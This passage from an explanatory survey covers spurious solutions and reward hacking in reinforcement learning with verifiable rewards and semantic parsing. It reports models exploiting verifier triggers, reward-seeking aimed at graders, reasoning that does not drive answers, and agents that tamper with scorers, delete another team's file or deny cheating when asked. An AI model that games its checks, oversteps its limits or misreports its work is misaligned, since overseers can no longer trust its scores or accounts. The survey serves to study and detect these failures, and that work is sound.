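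A developer can also use a critic to screen the problems before training, instead of judging rollouts. The critic reads a sample of passing solutions to each problem, and the developer repairs or removes the problems where most of those solutions are flawed. This loses some hard problems and does nothing about flaws that appear later. But the reward doesn't depend on how the policy writes its reasoning, so training doesn't reward it for hiding its shortcuts, and the developer can still learn something by reading that reasoning.

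## Comparing solutions across samples and examples

Even without a critic, a learner can compare its solution to one problem with its solutions to others. In the athletics table, a parser can get the right answer to "Where did the last 1st place finish occur?" by translating "last" as "with the largest time", but that translation would fail on most other questions containing "last". Ordinary training already benefits from this inconsistency, because updates towards unrelated spurious programs tend to cancel. Some semantic parsing researchers also built the comparison into training, assuming that only correct translations recur across examples.

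### Sharing programs between similar sentences

The NLVR sentences "There are exactly 3 yellow squares touching the wall" and "There are at least 2 blue circles touching the wall" need the same program apart from a few constants. Goldman and colleagues, who could not train a parser on NLVR's true/false labels alone, made use of this overlap. They wrote a lexicon of 25 words and their program equivalents, sorted into seven types such as colours, shapes and numbers. Replacing each listed word with its type turns both sentences into the same *abstract example*:

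`There are QUANTIFIER NUMBER COLOUR SHAPE touching the wall`

About 200 abstract sentences cover roughly half of the 3,163 sentences in the training set. During training, the parser keeps a cache that records how well each abstract program has done on each abstract sentence:

1. For a new sentence, it looks up the ten abstract programs with the highest average reward so far and fills in the new sentence's colours, numbers and so on.
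2. It adds these programs to its beam search. It also adds their unfinished beginnings at every step, so that it can complete them differently.
3. It runs the resulting programs on the sentence's four images and updates the average rewards.

Under the four-image rule, an unrelated wrong program has about a 1 in 16 chance of earning a reward on one sentence, but only a 1 in 4,096 chance on each of three sentences of the same form together. The correct abstract program should succeed every time, so its average reward will soon be clearly higher.

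The finished parser predicted 82.5% of the labels in the hidden test set correctly, 14.7 points more than the best earlier system. It did not learn only from labels, though. Goldman and colleagues wrote programs by hand for 106 abstract sentences, generated about 6,000 sentences with programs from them, and trained the parser on these first. Their results on the development set help to separate the contributions:

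| Training | Labels right | Sentences with all four labels right |
|---|---|---|
| Generated examples only | 77.7% | 52.4% |
| Generated examples, then labels without the cache | 77.2% | 56.1% |
| Labels with the cache, no generated examples | 71.4% | 41.2% |
| Full method | 85.7% | 67.4% |
| Full method, but rewarding each image separately | 58.2% | 11.2% |

Training on labels added eight points to what the parser had learned from the generated examples when it used the cache, but almost nothing when it didn't. The cache also depends on a fairly strict reward, as the last row shows. Answering "true" every time gets 55.3% of the labels right, so rewarding each image separately left the parser barely better than that.

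The cache can't remove a mistake that many sentences share. Goldman and colleagues' parser sometimes read "there are 2" as "exactly 2" when they meant "at least 2", and the two readings give the same result on most images. (Lee and colleagues, working on the same dataset, treated "exactly 2" as the correct reading of one such sentence, so even people don't always agree about what to reward.)

### Rewarding consistent readings of a phrase

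A cache of this kind helps only when whole sentences have the same form. *Enforcing Consistency in Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing* (Gupta, Singh and Gardner, 2021) compares parts of sentences instead. "There is a yellow object above a black object" and "There are 2 boxes with a yellow object above a black object" both contain "a yellow object above a black object", and the correct programs should translate that phrase in the same way.

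To find the part of a program that translates the phrase, they used the parser's attention weights, which indicate how much each word influenced each program token. If at least 60% of a token's attention falls on the phrase, the token counts as part of its translation. The reward for a program z is then its ordinary four-image reward R(z) plus

C(z) = Σ p(z′ | x′) S(z, z′)

The sum runs over passing programs z′ for the related sentence x′, and p is the probability the parser gives each one. S is the F1 score for the overlap between the two translations of the phrase. If z′ translates the phrase with `yellow`, `above` and `black`, a program that uses the same three functions scores 1. A program that uses only `yellow` has a precision of 1 but a recall of one third, so it scores 0.5.

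This works only if correct programs have matching parts, and in the existing programming language for NLVR they often did not. The language had special functions that combined several steps, so "items of at least two different colors" became one function when the sentence was about all the objects and another when it was about a box. Gupta, Singh and Gardner replaced these with a general function for filtering boxes. On the public test set, this change alone raised the share of sentences with all four labels right from 61.3% to 69.6%, and adding the consistency reward raised it to 71.0%. On the hidden test set, the two changes together raised it from 64.3% to 74.0%.

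So most of the improvement came from a language in which the same phrase could have the same translation everywhere, which should help any method that learns from many examples. The reward has two weaknesses. Because it adds C to R instead of multiplying them, a program that fails on the images can still get some reward for matching its neighbour. Two sentences can also share a wrong translation, and the reward then reinforces the mistake in both.

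### Learning from programs that fail

Guo, Lou and colleagues (2021), in *Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing by Learning from Mistakes*, trained their parser on wrong programs that most methods discard. A program that gives the wrong answer to one question is correct for some other question. Suppose the question is "Who won the most silver medals?" and the parser writes a program that returns the nation with the fewest. A grammar that the researchers wrote by hand turns this program into "Which nation has the least silver?", and the parser trains on the new question and the program as a correct pair.

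The pair teaches the parser to associate `argmin` with "least", which also affects the programs it writes for other questions. In the medal table, the nation with the fewest gold medals also won the most silver, so a program that uses `argmin` on the Gold column answers the original question correctly. The answer check can't reject that program, but a parser that has learned this association is less likely to write it.

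Accuracy on the development set of WikiTableQuestions rose from 47.2% to 53.6%, and on WikiSQL from 79.8% to 87.4%. WikiSQL has annotated programs, so Guo, Lou and colleagues could check whether right answers came from right programs. Among the programs that gave the right answer, the share equivalent to the annotated one rose from 79.0% to 87.3%. Spurious programs therefore became less common as accuracy rose, which we couldn't tell from accuracy alone.

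Using failed programs mattered less than the method's name suggests. When the researchers generated questions from random programs instead, accuracy on WikiTableQuestions was still 53.0%. Most of the benefit seems to come from having many pairs in which the program is known to match the question.

For RLVR on code, a language model could likewise describe what a failing program does and turn the description into a new task. Unlike the grammar's questions, though, these descriptions would not be guaranteed to match their programs. Written reasoning is harder to reuse this way, since an invalid argument may not be a correct solution to any task.

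### Why voting on answers cannot expose a spurious solution

Language models make another kind of comparison easy, because a policy can write many solutions to the same problem. *Majority-vote training* uses the most common final answer among the rollouts as the reference answer, so nobody has to know the right answer, and gives a reward of 1 to the rollouts that agree with it.

Suppose a policy samples eight rollouts for "the largest prime less than 10". Four check for primes and get 7, two take the second largest odd number and also get 7, and two answer 9. The majority answer is 7, which is correct, and the six rollouts that reached it each get an advantage of +0.58. Voting doesn't separate the valid method from the odd-number shortcut, because both give 7.

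If the limit is 20, the shortcut gives 17 and the valid method gives 19. When five of the eight rollouts use the shortcut, 17 wins the vote. The shortcut then gets an advantage of +0.77 and the valid method gets −1.29, so training pushes the policy away from the valid method. With a real reference answer, the signs would be reversed.

Voting can still produce large gains. *What is Reinforcement Learning?*, an overview of the field, reports that test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), which introduced majority-vote rewards, more than tripled accuracy on AIME 2024. A simple calculation suggests how this can happen without any new information. Suppose that on 60 of 100 problems the policy's most common answer is right, and it gives that answer half the time. On the other 40, a wrong answer is more common, and the policy is right 20% of the time. Its average accuracy is 38%. If training makes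 the policy always give its most common answer, accuracy rises to 60% overall but falls from 20% to zero on the 40 harder problems.

Training on votes can therefore raise the average score while making the policy more confident in its wrong answers on the problems where it most needs correction. Once all the rollouts for a problem agree, every advantage is zero, so the policy can correct a wrong consensus on that problem only through what it learns from other problems.

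The reward also does nothing to prevent a complete collapse. A policy that answers "1" to every problem receives the maximum reward, while one whose rollouts agree 70% of the time receives an average of 0.7. Whether training leads to such a collapse depends on how often the policy initially gives such an answer and how long training continues. Lee and colleagues saw a mild version of this problem when they weighted votes by their parser's own probabilities.

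*MS-TTRL* (2026) describes an extension of TTRL that adds verification and exploration steps to encourage different lines of reasoning across rollouts. This should help when a policy settles on an answer too early, but it doesn't show which lines of reasoning are valid, since a varied group can include several bad methods that happen to give the same answer. Separating those methods requires comparing them on other problems, where their answers differ.

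### When one false reward works on every problem

Comparisons across problems have a limit of their own, because some spurious solutions recur just as reliably as correct ones. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, studied this by deliberately adding errors to a verifier for sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Their study is the source of the "python" result from Gupta and Joshi's survey. These are some of their results for a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters, scored by a verifier without errors:

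| Verifier used in training | Right on a single attempt | Right at least once in 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| (Untrained model) | 20.6% | 86.2% |
| No errors | 85.6% | 91.0% |
| Accepts half of all wrong answers, at random | 82.2% | 89.2% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 87.4% |
| Accepts any output containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 90.0% |
| Accepts any output containing "python" | 0.6% | 4.0% |

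Accepting half of all wrong answers lowered performance by only 3.4 points, because the policy couldn't learn to cause the errors. The two words did far more damage, even though they triggered few false rewards at first.

With "Certainly", the policy learned to open with the word and then mostly did correct arithmetic. Soon almost every rollout earned a reward, so the advantages shrank towards zero and accuracy stopped rising. The 16-attempt figure shows that the policy could still do the sums. With "python", the policy wrote something that looked like Python code, followed by an invented output, rather than simply inserting the word. This replaced the arithmetic, and even 16 attempts rarely produced a right answer.

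To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues define the *conditional advantage* of a trigger t as

C(t) = average of A* over the outputs that contain t

where A* is the advantage an output would get from a perfect verifier. It is positive if outputs with the trigger tend to be better than average. They then chose 51 three-word phrases and trained an Olmo model separately with each one as the trigger. Four of the runs show the pattern:

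| Phrase | Share of outputs before training | Conditional advantage | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

A phrase that accompanies good arithmetic spreads along with it, and progress then stalls because the phrase is enough to earn the reward. Soubki and colleagues demonstrated the spread in a toy policy trained with GRPO, where a trait that earned nothing by itself became more common if it tended to accompany good actions. A phrase that accompanies bad answers can either die out or spread. "Let me verify" was rare enough to die out while the policy learned to do the sums. "Reason step by" comes from the prompt, and the policy ended up repeating the prompt instead of answering.

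The policy didn't learn to exploit "python" when the word triggered a false reward only half the time, probably because correct arithmetic came to earn more reward. The runs in which the trigger worked 80% of the time fit this explanation. Training was much slower, and the Qwen model's accuracy began to collapse but recovered after about step 100. Gupta and Joshi attribute the 50% result to a low conditional advantage, but that measure doesn't depend on how often the trigger works.

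Egashira and colleagues used artificial errors and a narrow task, though a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model showed the same broad pattern. The outcome also depends on what the model writes before training. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python", so the trigger had no effect on it.

The assumption behind the semantic parsing methods fails here. "python" works on every sum, so a cache like Goldman and colleagues' would rank it first, with an average reward of 1. A consistency reward would also be high, since the policy treats every problem the same way. Unlike the scattered gaps in the MBPP tests, this flaw affects every task, so the policy learns the same trick from every example.

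Occasional use of a reliable verifier can help. When Egashira and colleagues used one at every tenth step, the runs that had stalled reached nearly normal accuracy. Preventing the "python" collapse required one at every second step. In most cases the policy kept writing the trigger but learned to combine it with correct arithmetic.

### Strategies aimed at the grader

The policy that writes "python" needs no information about its verifier. A more capable model could infer what a grader probably rewards and adapt to each new one, a skill that would be useful in every environment that has a grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls this *reward-seeking*. In one of its examples, a user asks for a random odd number, but a stray block of metadata indicates that a grader rewards even ones. The model reasons that it should give an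 even number and answers 4.

Reward-seeking is different from reward hacking, which means earning reward through behaviour the designers did not intend. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, describes a model that considers writing code to fit the tests, decides that a grader would probably notice, and solves the task properly, so it is seeking reward but not hacking. A model that always skips difficult tests out of habit may be hacking without seeking reward.

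Since a model may not write down such reasoning, Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, measured whether its behaviour depends on its beliefs about the grader. They train two copies of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. The documents for one copy imply that graders reward a certain coding style and that users prefer the opposite style. The documents for the other copy reverse the two preferences. The *grader gap* is

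rate of the style when graders reward it − rate of the style when users prefer it

If the first copy uses the style 80% of the time and the second 20%, the gap is 60 points in the grader's favour. A model that followed users would have a negative gap. Both copies read about both styles, so the gap can't be explained by the model using a style more simply because it read about it.

The researchers applied the test to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. The grader gap tended to grow as training went on, while gaps between other authorities, such as users and the developer, stayed near zero. In one honesty test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then finds that it can't finish the task without that tool. The model's beliefs about what the grader rewarded affected whether it kept its promise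 much more in the late version than in the early one.

To check the method, they tested a model that Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained to reward-hack. Its grader gap for one coding style was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model.

The growth in o3's grader gap may not be general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the LessWrong user vigji (2026) tried to replicate it in Olmo 3, using published versions from before and after RLVR, and found no such growth. Olmo 3 and o3 differ in too many ways for the comparison to show what made o3's gap grow.

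### Why variety may strengthen some shortcuts

One possible cause is the variety of the training tasks. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research and collaborators, 2026) gives a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, with the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

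A rough calculation shows why. Suppose a run has 1,000 updates, spread evenly over unrelated tasks. Each update adds 0.05 to the log-odds of the method specific to that task, and 0.01 to the log-odds of a general strategy that earns some reward everywhere. (The log-odds of a probability p are log(p / (1 − p)).)

| Number of tasks | Total gain for each task's own method | Total gain for the general strategy |
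|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 10 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 |
| 50 | 1 | 10 |

An update on any task strengthens the general strategy, though by less than it strengthens the method specific to that task. With enough tasks, the policy doesn't train on any one of them long enough to learn that task's method well, so it comes to rely more on the general strategy.

Reward-seeking may start out much rarer, but *Physics of RL* finds in its toy model that enough variety can make up for this. On a log-log plot, the boundary between runs where reward-seeking wins and runs where it loses is roughly a straight line, so if reward-seeking starts out ten times rarer, multiplying the variety by some fixed factor cancels the difference.

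Variety should also strengthen good general strategies, such as checking one's arithmetic or reading the problem carefully, because they too help on nearly every task. The danger comes from cases where the output that scores highest differs from the output of doing the task properly, because reward-seeking gets more reward than good general reasoning only in those cases. They are few in a varied set of tasks with accurate verifiers, but many if the tasks share a flaw, such as one weak judge that grades everything.

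Variety in the tasks therefore weakens spurious solutions that work by accident on one task, but it may strengthen a strategy aimed at the grader, because the tasks share the grader. The evidence for the first effect is much better. The prediction about reward-seeking rests mainly on mathematical models. The o3 result is consistent with that prediction but doesn't test it, because the researchers followed one run over time rather than comparing runs with different amounts of variety.

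### How to tell which kind it is

A developer who finds spurious solutions can change the task, the grader and the model's beliefs about the grader, one at a time. The expected results follow from how each kind of solution earns its reward:

| Change | Accident tied to one task | Fixed trick, such as writing "python" | Reward-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model solves a new version of the problem | Usually stops earning reward | Still earns reward | Still earns reward |
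| A more reliable verifier scores the same outputs | May still pass, if the answer is right | Fails | Fails if the model exploited a flaw |
| Two copies of the model learn opposite beliefs about the grader | No difference | No difference | They behave differently |

In the first test, the model has to write a new solution. Rerunning the old solution can mislead, because a list of labels for one train puzzle fails on the next puzzle even if the model would write a new list for it. The test also needs the original grader, since a better grader would reject a trick that training still rewards.

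The second test requires a verifier that doesn't share the first one's flaws, but it only has to check a sample of outputs. If the outputs it rejects share a feature, such as an opening phrase, the developer can estimate how common the feature is and whether it occurs more often with right or wrong answers. These two quantities best predicted the outcome in Egashira and colleagues' experiments. They can be misleading if measured only once, because a trick may first appear late in training.

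The third test takes the most resources because it requires training two copies of the model, and it can miss related motives. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that a model might pursue something close to reward, and that this is at least as plausible as pursuing reward itself. For example, a model that pursued deployment might not respond to beliefs about which code a training grader scores highly.

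The results point to different repairs. For accidents, the developer can add more problems or more versions of the same ones. For a fixed trick, it is better to repair the verifier, because new problems graded the same way would only reinforce the trick. Reward-seeking is harder to correct, because a model that behaves well only when it expects a grader to reward it can pass a stricter check and still be seeking reward. Højmark and colleagues warn that training against its misbehaviour may only change what it expects to be rewarded. They recommend testing for reward-seeking at different stages of training instead of waiting until after deployment.

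## Finding out what a trained model has learned

The check used in training can't reveal spurious solutions, because they pass it by definition. To judge the trained model, a developer needs evidence that training did not reward. Semantic parsing researchers could get this evidence by reading the program behind each answer. A language model's written reasoning is a less reliable record of how it reached its answer, so evaluating the model takes several tests, each of which misses something.

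### Answer accuracy and program accuracy

In *HiTab*, Cheng, Dong and colleagues (2021) measured both answer accuracy and program accuracy for parsers trained only on answers. Their dataset has 10,672 questions about 3,597 tables from statistical reports and Wikipedia, and nearly all the tables have nested headings. The researchers wrote correct programs for 150 development questions and checked how often a parser reached the right answer with a wrong program. They also trained a second version of each parser using hints that marked the cells and calculations behind each answer.

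| Training | Right answers | Spurious share of right answers | Right answers from right programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 42.7% | 39.3% | 26% |
| MML | 38.9% | 22.7% | 30% |
| MAPO | 43.5% | 19.0% | 35% |
| REINFORCE with hints | 44.0% | 23.9% | 33% |
| MML with hints | 45.4% | 10.3% | 41% |
| MAPO with hints | 44.8% | 10.7% | 40% |

The last column is an estimate that combines the other two. It treats the spurious rates as shares of the right answers, because a rate such as 19.0% doesn't correspond to a whole number of questions out of 150.

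Without hints, answer accuracy overstates program accuracy by 8 to 17 points, and REINFORCE scores higher than MML on answer accuracy but lower on estimated program accuracy. Each spurious rate was estimated from only about 60 right answers, so a larger sample could change the ranking by program accuracy, but the 17-point gap for REINFORCE is too large to be sampling error. Answer accuracy can also understate progress. Hints raised REINFORCE's answer accuracy by only 1.3 points but its estimated program accuracy by about 8.

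No table appeared in both the training and development sets, so these spurious programs gave right answers on tables that were new to the parser. Running an old program on a new table can reveal that it was right by accident, but the parser writes a new program for each question, and that program can also be right by accident. In one HiTab table, the rows for the Department of Defense and "Other" both list 2.5% as the share of doctoral students supported, so a program that reads the wrong one of these rows still gets the right answer.

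Unseen tables are a better test of whether a parser's general habits carry over. MAPO with hints answered 44.3% of questions correctly on the ordinary test set, but only 32.6% when Cheng and colleagues also drew the training and test tables from different subject areas.

Running each program on several worlds gives a closer estimate of program accuracy without anyone reading the program. On NLVR's hidden test set, Goldman and colleagues' parser got 82.5% of the labels right, but it got all four labels right for only 63.9% of sentences. Lee and colleagues' later parser scored 89.4% and 76.3% on the same two measures. A parser that wrote the right program for 65% of sentences and guessed on the rest would get 65% + 35%/2 = 82.5% of the labels right, and all four right for about 67% of sentences, which is roughly how Goldman and colleagues' parser scored.

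Comparing programs symbol by symbol can be too strict. Li and colleagues call 5 + (4 × 3) a mistaken translation of "five plus three times four", although the order of the factors never changes the result. A useful measure of program accuracy has to accept equivalent programs.

### Whether the model uses its reasoning

A spurious program uses the wrong method, but executing it is always what produces the answer. A language model can write out one method and reach its answer by another, so an evaluator has to check both whether the written reasoning is valid and whether the model used it.

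In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Qinan Yu and colleagues at Stanford introduce two measures of the link between reasoning and answer. The first, *causal importance of reasoning* (CIR), shows how much the answer depends on the written reasoning. They cut the reasoning off after each token and make the model answer immediately. If p_k is the probability the model gives to its original answer after k tokens, and T is the length of the full reasoning, then

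CIR = (1/T) Σ JS(p_k, p_T)

where the sum runs over every cut-off point. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how different two probability distributions are, applied here to the chances of giving and not giving that answer. If the answer has a probability of 90% from the start and stays there, CIR is zero. If the probability stays at 10% for the first nine tenths of the reasoning and then jumps to 90%, CIR is about 0.48, using logarithms to base 2. A model that works out the answer halfway and spends the other half checking it would score lower, even though it needed the first half.

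*Sufficiency of reasoning* (SR) measures whether a reader can reach the answer from the reasoning alone. The researchers delete any statement of the answer from the reasoning and give the rest to another model, GPT-4o-mini, once with the question and once without. SR is 1 if GPT-4o-mini gives the same answer both times and 0 otherwise. The test is lenient because reasoning can skip steps and still point to one answer.

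Researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of automatically generated problems, using 20,000 examples per task. CIR fell on 19 tasks and SR on 17. On 18 tasks, CIR ended below 0.1, so cutting the reasoning short hardly affected the answer.

On eight tasks with scores near zero, which involved logic puzzles or manipulating bits and matrices, SR fell from about 0.2 to below 0.1 during training. In one task, which requires applying a series of operations to a matrix, the model's accuracy improved, but its reasoning shrank to a general plan with no intermediate matrices. A Llama model trained on futoshiki, a number puzzle, ended up writing "reasoning process here", a placeholder copied from its prompt.

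Yu and colleagues then trained models to answer the same tasks without reasoning. On tasks where CIR and SR had both ended below 0.15, these models did about as well as the ones that wrote reasoning, averaging 5.3 points higher in accuracy. On tasks where either measure had ended high, the models that wrote reasoning were 18 points more accurate. The low scores therefore don't show that the answers were flukes, because the models had apparently learned to do some tasks without writing out the steps, which makes their written reasoning a poor guide to how they did them.

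Harder problems gave better results. On the hardest level of the MATH benchmark, accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. On ReasoningGym, CIR and SR rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model also ended with higher SR on more tasks than the 3-billion-parameter one. The study tested no larger models, so its results don't show how common the problem is among the leading models of late 2026.

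Neither measure tests whether the reasoning is valid. The next table shows what one would expect for three kinds of solution.

| Solution | Answer when the numbers change | Answer depends on the reasoning | Reader can get the answer from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the second largest odd number as the largest prime | Often wrong | Yes | Yes |
| Remembers the answer, then writes a sound derivation | Often wrong | No | Yes |
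| Transforms a matrix correctly but writes a vague plan | Right | No | No |

The odd-number shortcut passes both reasoning tests, as a spurious program would. An expert reading the solutions would catch the shortcut but would probably miss the remembered answer. CoT-Pass@K has the same limitation, because it requires valid reasoning but doesn't test whether the model used that reasoning to reach its answer.

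Training can improve both measures. When the model learned from 64 worked solutions by a stronger model before RLVR, SR on the eight weak tasks reached about 0.65. Adding CIR or SR to the reward also raised both measures without lowering accuracy. The policy could have raised SR just by repeating the question in its reasoning, so the researchers rescored the reasoning after deleting any paraphrases of the question, and the improvement remained. A developer who puts either measure in the reward needs a different one for the final evaluation.

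### When the reasoning and the answer disagree

Sometimes a model's reasoning contradicts its answer, which shows without any intervention that the answer didn't come from the reasoning. In *CORA*, Cao, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied this in vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They trained four Qwen models with GRPO and had GPT-5 compare the reasoning's conclusion with the final answer. They counted a response as inconsistent if the two differed or if the reasoning reached no clear conclusion.

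After training, the newest 7-billion-parameter model was inconsistent in 8% to 16% of responses, depending on the benchmark. An older model of the same size was inconsistent in 30% of its responses on PuzzleVQA, a set of visual puzzles. The smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, answered 51% of those puzzles correctly, but GPT-5 judged all its responses inconsistent. Inconsistency persisted throughout training and often got worse. In inconsistent responses, the final answer was right more often than the conclusion of the reasoning, as one would expect when only the answer is rewarded.

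Cao and colleagues then trained a small classifier to detect these mismatches and added its score to the reward. For the newest 7-billion-parameter model, inconsistency on PuzzleVQA fell from 16.3% to 3.4%, and accuracy rose from 76.1% to 76.6%. The smallest model's accuracy on those puzzles rose from 51% to 63%, but 99.9% of its responses were still inconsistent.

In *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, Zhao, Shah and colleagues at Apple (2026) took five open models that other groups had trained with reinforcement learning and started the models' reasoning with a false claim about the image. Several models still gave many right answers, but often after reasoning that supported a wrong one. The models that stayed most accurate were also the most inconsistent in this way. Someone who looked only at accuracy would conclude that these models had noticed the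 false claim and corrected it.

When the researchers suppressed the reasoning, accuracy usually changed by less than three points. One model, ViGoRL-Spatial, became more accurate on all five benchmarks. In the team's training runs, accuracy rose while the reasoning and answers became less consistent with each other. Closed commercial models made similar mistakes but were more consistent, so the inconsistency may come from how developers train the open models.

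Agreement between the reasoning and the answer is weaker evidence than a high CIR. Zhao and colleagues point out that their measure compares the text of the reasoning with the answer and doesn't show what happened inside the model. A model can arrive at an answer first and then generate reasoning that agrees with it.

In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) planted arithmetic errors in solutions by a 1-billion-parameter Olmo model and trained simple classifiers to detect the errors from the model's internal activity at 13 stages of RLVR. The classifiers' score stayed between 0.80 and 0.84, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while the model's first-attempt accuracy on school maths problems rose from 58.0% to 61.3%. Bangera and Gupta conclude that training changed which answers the model gave but not how it represented errors. However, the gain in accuracy was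 small, and the first stage they examined was 200 steps into training, so they would have missed any earlier change.

### What random rewards can teach

A model's score can rise even when the reward contains no information about which answers are right. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when they rewarded correct answers.

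A *spurious reward* fails to distinguish right answers from wrong ones, or even favours wrong ones. A spurious solution, by contrast, passes a check that usually does distinguish right from wrong, as when a program finds Thailand by looking for the largest race time. Random rewards accept right and wrong answers equally often, so J is zero and the earlier theory predicts no improvement on average, which is roughly what Rad and colleagues found with code.

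*Spurious Rewards* attributes the unexpected gain to *clipping*, a limit that GRPO places on how far a batch of rollouts can change each token's probability. Suppose the limit is 20% in either direction. A token with a probability of 0.9 would have an upper limit of 1.08, which no probability can reach, so clipping never blocks an upward push. It does block further downward pushes once the probability falls below 0.72. Random rewards push up and down equally often, and the pushes would cancel on average without clipping. Clipping therefore tends to make already likely tokens more likely.

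Qwen2.5-Math often wrote out solutions as Python-style code without running it. Random rewards raised the frequency of this behaviour from 65% to over 90%, and in this model it tends to accompany right answers. Making a behaviour more common helps only if it accompanies good solutions, and in Egashira and colleagues' "python" experiment, writing such code did not.

Another explanation is contamination, meaning that the model saw the test problems before RLVR. Gupta and Joshi cite a test in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B saw only the beginning of each MATH-500 problem and reproduced the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that spurious rewards lead Qwen2.5 to retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning.

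The strength of the model may matter too. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) finds that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes how varied the policy's outputs are. If the outputs become less varied, the policy gives its most common answer more often. This raises accuracy on problems where that answer is right, so a strong model should gain more than a weak one. The paper also argues that its own training problems were not among the listed sources of Qwen2.5-Math's training data, though that doesn't rule out contamination of the test problems.

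These explanations are compatible, since clipping explains how random rewards can change a policy, while contamination and model strength explain why the change might raise its score. Gupta and Joshi regard the question as open. A developer could separate recall from skill by testing the randomly rewarded model on problems with changed numbers, where a better way of working would still help but remembered answers would not.

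*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) provides evidence that recall alone does not explain why accuracy can improve after training with random rewards. It trained a version of OLMo-2 with random rewards on prompts that had random tokens in place of questions. When the prompts also contained an instruction to solve a maths problem, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Random tokens without the instruction gave a very different result. Since the training included no real problems, it could not have reinforced remembered answers to them. The model may have learned to follow the instruction to show its reasoning and put its answer on a marked line.

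The same pattern appeared in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, although *Spurious Rewards* had found that random rewards often failed to help Llama3 and OLMo2. The effect therefore probably depends on the model's stage of training and the prompt as well as the model family.

A run with random rewards is therefore a useful control, like a placebo in a drug trial. In the Qwen experiment, random rewards produced about three quarters of the 29.1-point gain from true rewards. A developer who saw only the 29.1 points would greatly overestimate how much the model had learned from the answers. The 7.7-point difference between the two runs is only a rough measure of that learning, because true rewards may have produced some of the same gain in a different way than random rewards did.

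Comparison with a randomly rewarded model can't show that a model trained on true rewards learned valid methods. In the train puzzles, a model that learned to list labels would easily beat the randomly rewarded model on the ordinary verifier, so both models need a stronger check.

### How often current agents cheat

Tests of AI agents cover more deliberate ways of passing a check. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one example, an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache deleted a file that another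 team was using.

These are some of the results for the 20 models:

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceX) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

We can learn little from these rates about accidental spurious solutions, because a model could do very well on Gray Swan's test and still reach many right answers by bad methods. A record of an agent's actions can show that it broke a rule by editing its scorer. But when a model solves the reflected-point problem by undoing two rounds instead of six, no rule is broken, and only someone who follows the mathematics will notice the mistake.

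Cheating can create the same gap between passing and solving that *HiTab* found in parsers. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and audited each attempt. The average pass rate was 41.5%, but the models solved only 26.1% of the tasks without cheating. The REINFORCE parser had almost the same figures, with 42.7% right answers and about 26% right programs, although it had no way to break a rule.

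Cheating rates also depend on the test. In cybersecurity tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute, GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of 475 runs and Claude 4.7 Opus in 9.1%, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. When the institute asked models afterwards whether they had done anything suspicious, they did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Evaluators should therefore examine what a model did instead of relying on its account.

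### An order for the tests

The first three steps below need only the starting model and the trained model. The last two require new training runs, so they matter most to someone who wants to show that a training method works.

1. **Score new tasks with a stronger check.** Use tasks that were not in training and a verifier with different weaknesses, such as a fuller test suite, and score several stages of training. The warning sign is a training score that keeps rising while the stronger score stalls or falls, as happened in the train puzzles after about 250 steps. A gap that stays constant is less worrying, because the stronger check makes mistakes too, as the extra tests did in the MBPP study.

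2. **Change the inputs.** Rerun the same code on new data, or rename the objects in a puzzle, as in Isomorphic Perturbation Testing. For written maths, change the numbers and have the model solve the problem again. Compare the average score on the changed problems with the score on the originals, for both the starting model and the trained one. If training raised the original score much more than the average on the variants, the model has probably learned shortcuts or come to rely more on remembered answers.

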